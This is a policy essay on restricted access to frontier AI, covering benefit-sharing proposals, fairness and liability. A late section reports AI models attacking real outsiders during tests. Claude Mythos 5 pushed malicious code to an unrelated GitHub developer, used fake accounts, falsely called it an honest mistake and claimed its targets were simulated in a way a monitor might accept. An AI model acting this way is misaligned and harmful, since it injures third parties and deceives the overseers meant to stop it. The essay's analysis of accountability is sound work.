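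Governments are trying to extend the exchange to other pathogens. On 20 May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Under it, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produced them, and donate at least half of that share. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, which is to set out the details.

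Governments missed their first deadline, in May 2026, for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). The following month, WHO's director-general and Brazil's president appealed for help (WHO, *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations*, 2026). In September, member states were still discussing which pathogens to cover, whether to leave out flu, and the role of laboratories and sequence databases (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the agreement's architects was worried about delay. After further talks in November, governments said they would finish the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS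 Annex*, 2026). Until then, a country that shares a dangerous new coronavirus has no guaranteed claim under the agreement to the vaccines that follow.

### One developer for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that a single international laboratory should develop all advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model above a computing limit, for which the paper suggested 10^24 operations. Cloud companies would enforce the ban, and members would withhold chips from countries that refused to join. The suggested limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would regulate developers, so today it would prohibit many models already in use.

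MAGIC would share research results first. It would begin with narrow systems for scientific problems, building on work such as AlphaFold, and check that the findings were safe before giving them to all members. Giving a discovery to one more country doesn't leave less for the others. If the laboratory later built safe general systems, members would also share the profits. Few countries would need access to the system itself. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most sensitive research.

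The monopoly makes the promise harder to trust, because a member of MAGIC would have no other supplier, whereas a country dissatisfied with Anthropic can try another company or an open-weight model. Hausenloy and colleagues want early, credible commitments that all nations can take part, but they don't specify how the benefits would be shared and deliberately set aside whether the plan is politically feasible.

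One of their precedents, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, is also weak. They cite it as having given developing countries access to medicines, but it mainly requires countries to protect patents, and poorer countries had to fight for clear permission to use its exceptions during the HIV epidemic.

Members would have more reason to trust MAGIC if the founding treaty entitled them to every approved scientific result by a fixed date, so that no host government could hold results back. They would also need a vote on what the laboratory studied, because MAGIC might otherwise deliver every result it promised while ignoring diseases found mainly in poor countries. The paper suggests a neutral host such as Singapore, which would make it harder for the United States or China to seize the laboratory or cut others off. Even so, the most powerful members would supply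 much of the money, chips and staff, and could withdraw them.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's plan leaves AI development with companies and national governments. Members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and keeping high-risk systems from non-members. The United States and its allies would lead, using their control over the supply of advanced chips. Countries that broke the rules could lose access to chips and advanced AI.

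Recipients could choose from several benefits, including subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to lead in deciding what is offered. He also warns against letting a recipient break the agreement and keep assets such as chips or model weights, so hosted services and finished results are better than hardware. A country that leaves may keep a software patch or a medicine, but neither helps it build a dangerous model.

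The plan is less convincing about what happens if the leading members break their promise. They could punish a recipient by cutting off its chips, while the recipient would have no comparable threat. Indonesia could bargain over flu because it had virus samples that other countries needed. Most countries could not build a frontier AI model soon, so their promise not to build one is worth little to the United States. The Netherlands, which has the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan, which makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, have much more bargaining power. A country with neither chips nor AI companies would have to offer something else, such as access to its market, diplomatic support or help in enforcing export controls.

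A reserve like the Kazakh fuel bank could make up for some of this weakness. Suppose the leading members promised poorer countries $10 billion a year in benefits and put $30 billion in an independent fund before the agreement began. If they later stopped paying, recipients would have three years of support while they looked for other suppliers. The trustees, not the donors, would have to decide whether someone had broken the agreement. Raising this much money would be difficult, and O'Keefe himself notes that arms control bodies have persistently lacked funds. Reserved computing capacity would be a weaker guarantee than cash if the computers were in the United States, where the government could block their use.

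The plan may also lose leverage. O'Keefe acknowledged that China was building an independent chip industry, and countries can already download strong Chinese models without accepting the plan's conditions. These alternatives make the plan harder to enforce but improve the countries' bargaining position, since the plan would have to offer them something better than free models.

### The windfall clause

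AI companies could also promise to share extremely large profits before they know whether they will earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2019) proposed a contract under which a company would give away a larger share of its profits as they grew relative to world economic output. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above that.

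Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Part of the profit | Amount | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Above 1% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

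The company would keep more than 90% of its profit. Its payment would come to about $49 per person each year if divided equally among 10 billion people, so the money would do more good if it went mainly to the poorest. The clause raises far less at lower profits. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profit would owe 1% of its profit above $120 billion, or $800 million.

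Promising to share a windfall is cheap while the windfall is unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of earning one, O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the expected cost in 2019 at about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. At a 10% chance, the cost would be ten times as high. Leading AI companies have become much more valuable since then, so signing the clause would now cost them more.

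*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models companies racing to develop powerful AI. In the model, companies gained from joining a windfall clause in a wide range of cases, joined more often when the race was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to leave after learning how capable their rivals were. The result supports windfall clauses in theory, but it depends on companies believing one another's commitments.

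OpenAI's history is a reason for doubt. The company capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, which Dennis and colleagues describe as similar in spirit to a windfall clause. When it restructured in 2025, it dropped the cap and the non-profit received a large shareholding instead, so the non-profit can still gain from the company's success.

A binding contract would be harder to abandon, though a company might still get around it. In the example, 20 separate companies earning $250 billion each would owe nothing, because each would fall below the $268 billion threshold. The contract would therefore have to count related companies as one and give auditors access to their accounts. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that careful drafting cannot prevent every evasion. They also concede that taxation might be better overall. But a clause needs only the company's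 consent, and the money can go abroad, while governments mostly spend taxes at home.

The clause places no obligations on poorer countries and gives them no say. A country that had given up access to a system in return for these payments would want the right to sue for them, or a trustee obliged to do so. It would also want some payment before any windfall, because a company could withhold its most useful model for years without ever earning 0.1% of world output.

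### Britain's proposed compact

Britain wants the G20 countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. Only the last covers benefits, and it calls for AI to be "built for science and medicine" and kept away from bad actors. The announcement doesn't include a fund, a right to results or a commitment to give other countries access.

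It does offer other countries the UK AI Security Institute's expertise to help make frontier models safe. Britain can share this expertise without owning a leading AI company, and a health ministry could use it when deciding whether to rely on a foreign model. But the offer would not entitle the ministry to a medicine or software fix that the model produced.

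## Fairness and accountability compared across the cases

A scheme that restricts AI can be unfair both to the applicants it refuses and to people who never applied. It can also leave nobody clearly responsible for harm. The table compares the nine cases on these points.

| Case | Gatekeeper | Published criteria | Reasons and appeal | How others benefit | Monitoring | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
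| US pathogen licences | CDC and the Department of Agriculture | Yes | Staff refused approval can appeal | Vaccines, drugs, tests | Inspections, incident reports | Fines on the laboratory; ordinary law for victims |
| Graded access (IAPS, MAIAM) | Developers or public bodies | In outline | No appeal described | Patches, services, weaker systems | Stricter as risk rises | Unsettled; IAPS suggests protecting careful developers |
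| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | General grounds only | None described | Patches | As for verified users since October | Unclear |
| Cyber verification | Anthropic, OpenAI | Detailed at Anthropic, looser at OpenAI | New application at Anthropic; one OpenAI customer told no appeal | Patches, testing services | Stored requests, automated flags | Mostly a matter of contract |
| Biology programmes | Anthropic, OpenAI | In part | No known appeal | Medicines, free tools, weaker models | Stored requests, customer's own checks | Mostly a matter of contract |
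| June export order | Commerce Department | No | No details, no appeal in the letters | Almost none while in force | Left to Anthropic | No compensation for customers cut off |
| Trusted partners | US officials and developers | No | None known | Repairs through Gold Eagle | Logs during government review | No known rule |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department | Yes | For developers, not users | No set channel | Audits, incident reports | Assessors almost immune |
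| International AI proposals | Member states or a joint laboratory | In outline | Mostly undecided | Money, hosted access, research results | Checks on chips and computing | Mostly undecided |

Of the schemes already in operation, only the pathogen programme combines detailed public rules, a right of appeal and published numbers of refusals. It took years to put all three in place, and the AI companies' programmes are less than a year old, so they may still add some of the features they lack.

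### Fair selection

A rule can apply to everyone and still be unfair if it excludes people for reasons unrelated to risk. Anthropic has a staffing rule for small testing firms, but it also accepts a recent credit for discovering a flaw. Without that alternative, the rule would exclude every one-person consultancy, however careful. Giving applicants several ways to prove the same skill makes a strict requirement fairer without lowering it.

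The June export order was also unfair to people who had little say in it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Who decides who gets to use a piece of software?* that a single government cut off a researcher in Berlin and a software team in Bangalore. Unlike American customers, German customers had no member of Congress to complain to.

Gatekeepers have some reason to keep their methods secret, since an impostor who knows exactly how a company detects false documents can prepare better ones. But a company can privately tell applicants which requirement they missed. An honest firm that isn't told why it was refused cannot correct a simple error, such as a reviewer confusing it with another company of the same name. Outsiders cannot detect bias either, because the AI companies' programme rules include no refusal numbers and US officials have not even published the list of trusted partners.

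Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when an AI company decides who may use its models. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which searches software for flaws, and also decides which security firms may use Mythos for similar work. A firm that Anthropic refuses cannot easily tell whether it failed a security requirement or looked like a competitor. There is no evidence that Anthropic has refused anyone for being a competitor, and Google, which builds rival models, was one of the first Glasswing partners. Still, IAPS suggests that an independent body check applicants who compete with the developer, which would remove much of the doubt. The idea is practical because outside companies already check identity documents.

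Governments have conflicts of interest too. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models while the company was in a dispute with the government over military uses of AI. A court could ask officials for their evidence in such a case, but an outside vetting firm would not help.

### Fair outcomes

Exclusion is easier to accept when the scheme still protects the people it excludes. The AlphaFold database did well by this standard because biologists anywhere could look up most of the natural protein structures they needed. Project Glasswing has done less well so far because maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws reported to them. Some excluded organisations, such as water utilities that cannot install a patch quickly, may be in more danger for a time after the patch is published.

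Early access can also give partners a commercial lead. The best evidence is Mosk's comparison of large firms with and without early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Customers who care about security might prefer the firms with access, but Mosk measured flaws and attacks rather than sales, so the size of any commercial advantage is unknown.

The terms of access affect how widely a company can benefit from getting a model early. Anthropic gave Glasswing's launch partners its model for defensive security work, which limits what else they could gain. Roughly 20 companies had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before everyone else. It is a general model, useful for far more than security, but their lead was short.

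AlphaFold 3 is a clearer example of a gatekeeper favouring an affiliate, because the ban on commercial use did not apply to Google DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs. That advantage lasted only about six months, a short time in drug development. But patents generally go to whoever files first, so a six-month lead could still determine who gets the patent on a particular molecule.

### Does restricted access create a dangerous gap in power?

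The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that restricting powerful AI could be more dangerous than sharing it. The essay was a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper by Anderljung and colleagues that discussed licences for developers. Its argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore keep people away from the full model and offer them only a limited service.
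2. People with the full model can do much more than people with the service. They can also use it to build better models, so their lead grows.
3. If AI becomes extremely powerful, others will do whatever is necessary to get a full model. Some will train their own, which cost about $100 million in 2023, or roughly 1.4% of a year's revenue for the smallest company on the list of 2,000 large firms that Howard cites. Others will use theft, bribery or blackmail.
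4. The public is left with the limited service and cannot defend itself against either group.

Howard argues that large gaps in power have historically led to violence and subjugation. Instead of licensing, Howard would support open models, hold people liable for harmful uses, and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. The argument depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. If it does not, Howard expects licensing to be a nuisance rather than a disaster.

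The argument against publishing a model's weights is that the developer cannot take them back, and so gives up every later means of intervention. A developer that has been too cautious can still publish its model later. Howard replies that restrictions may be just as hard to reverse, because the companies that benefit from them will have the power to keep them.

So far the gap has been shorter than Howard feared. Open-weight models matched the restricted Mythos Preview within about four to seven months. But the gap closed because other developers were free to publish their models, and a worldwide licensing requirement for building or releasing models might have prevented that. Howard's argument is therefore stronger against such a requirement than against one company's decision to restrict its own model. Companies may also be further ahead with models they use only internally.

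An incident in July 2026 supports Howard's claim about defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), those models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and the exposed passwords in house. It did not present this as a reason to abandon safeguards, and verified access might have solved the problem. However, the intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, and Anthropic aims to decide on access in two days even in its fastest tier, so a defender would need approval before the attack.

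The same incident also counts against Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. On that basis, Howard proposed regulating uses such as medicine. But one of the OpenAI models was still in development, and the harm happened during an internal test, so rules that covered only finished products in risky fields would not have applied.

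Open access also does less for defence where the main delay is in repairing software or delivering vaccines, not in finding the problem.

The power to intervene helps only if somebody notices the problem. OpenAI learned what its models had done only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Overall, the evidence favours restricting a model that is well ahead of open models, provided that outside defenders can get help quickly. The case for restriction weakens once an open model can do the same things.

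### The UK test in July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an authorised user with a legitimate purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. Across 10 of those runs, models took 19 actions against people or organisations outside the test.

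Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none.

The most serious attack began when Mythos 5 could not solve a challenge by the permitted methods. Without checking properly, it concluded that the target computer used software from a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project's developer had no connection to the test. The model used an anonymity network to create an account and proposed a change that contained malicious code. After another developer warned about the code, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and used fake accounts to press for approval, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used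 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer refused the change.

In another case, one copy of a model left public messages offering to cooperate with other copies working on the same challenge. Later copies found and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI noticed the incident on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual traffic. It stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

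The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters against hacking, to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. It had not told the models to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. Some challenges were also faulty, because the instructions ruled out the part of the network that led to the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack that part of the network in seven of 10 such runs. But it also went beyond the test in some runs where its instructions were correct.

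The public cannot use Mythos 5 under these conditions. Approved users work under conditions closer to these because Mythos 5 lacks the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Did the model think the people were real?

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using simulations with no internet connection. They restarted the model at a point just before the attack, using a summary of its earlier work, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 attacked in every run they observed. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.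 After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

They also put eight models through 100 invented scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
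| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The newer Claude models did much better, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious only because they recognised a test. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated.

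Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor may accept a model's false claim that its target is simulated, which matters for any scheme that relies on monitoring. They report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident for this reason. Vetting would not have helped either, because it is meant to screen out dishonest users, such as the insider suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks. AISI was honest, and its model still attacked strangers.

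### Who was answerable?

AISI was best placed to prevent the attacks, because it controlled the internet connection, the instructions and the monitoring. It accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models improved. It also had a recent warning, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, four days before the first attack in AISI's test. In AISI's defence, evaluators commonly tested models this way, and four days is a short time to redesign a test.

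Anthropic shares some responsibility, because nobody asked its model to deceive people. Its models had also attacked real systems before. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test by one of Anthropic's partners. The partner had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic did not discover this until August, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, two days after AISI stopped its test. Earlier detection could have given AISI a more direct warning.

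The state was a user, since AISI is part of a British government department. This makes it harder to say who should hold AISI to account. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, and a ministry investigating its own institute would have a conflict of interest. AISI and Anthropic are sharing the records with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. METR can find fault publicly, but it cannot order anyone to pay compensation.

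AISI has answered for the incident mainly by explaining it and changing its methods. It published its first account within a week, contacted the affected people and worked with GitHub to remove what the models had left behind. It has searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour and tightened its controls on internet access. The public usually learns less than this about a company's private use of a restricted model. A licence could require the same of every user by setting deadlines for reporting incidents and warning victims.

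### What the law says

It would be difficult to prosecute anyone in Britain for an attack like this. The main offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only to someone who intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. Another offence applies to causing an act "to be done", but HSF Kramer doubts that it covers an operator who did not know what the AI agent would do. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the law may not cover companies that negligently or recklessly release such a system. In the United States, Ryan Calo of the Tech Policy Lab thinks a criminal case would probably fail because prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness.

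A victim has a better chance in a civil court. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the victim would have to sue the people or organisations behind it, most likely for negligence. The case would depend mainly on whether the defendants could have foreseen the harm, which the July incidents make easier to prove in future cases. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds that a court may also consider whether the agent understood it was acting against real people.

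Under English law, the developer may be liable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, concluded that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior argues that AI companies are often best placed to take primary responsibility, but that those who deploy a model may share it if their choices contribute to harm. On that view, if someone had suffered damage, AISI would probably be at least partly liable because of its open internet connection.

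Employers are liable for many wrongs that employees commit at work, even ones the employer knew nothing about. Nobody has established that the same rule applies to AI agents. The law professor Gabriel Weil says in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently for now.

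A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes closing this gap by making whoever deploys a model liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. The rule is simple to apply when a company runs its own model, as OpenAI did. For restricted access, it needs to define who counts as the deployer, because Anthropic may run the model while a licensed customer directs it.

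Product liability law offers little help to businesses. Britain's Consumer Protection Act does not cover software, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026). New EU rules will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and they make it easier for victims to obtain evidence. But they protect only consumers, who must still show that the product was defective. If an AI agent damaged a small company's systems, the company would have to rely on other laws.

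Courts may soon have to settle some of these questions. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not take legal action, but OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open question. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the remaining gaps especially serious for companies that develop models.

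### What contracts can and cannot do

Contracts between developers and licensed users mostly determine which of the two bears a loss. For example, the OpenAI terms make a customer cover certain third-party claims. An outsider like the GitHub maintainer has not signed such a contract and normally cannot rely on it.

Suppose a small security firm has approved access to a restricted model. While testing a client's network, the model breaks into a hospital's systems and causes $20 million of damage. The firm can pay only $2 million. If the firm alone is liable, the hospital bears the other $18 million. If a court also holds the developer fully liable, the hospital can recover the full $20 million, and the developer can recover at most $2 million of that from the firm.

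The hospital's position therefore depends more on whether the law lets it sue the developer than on the contract. The IAPS proposal to give careful developers legal protection could make defensive access more common, but the hospital might then have to pay for the harm. A gatekeeper could reduce that risk by requiring approved users to carry insurance, as most countries require of drivers.
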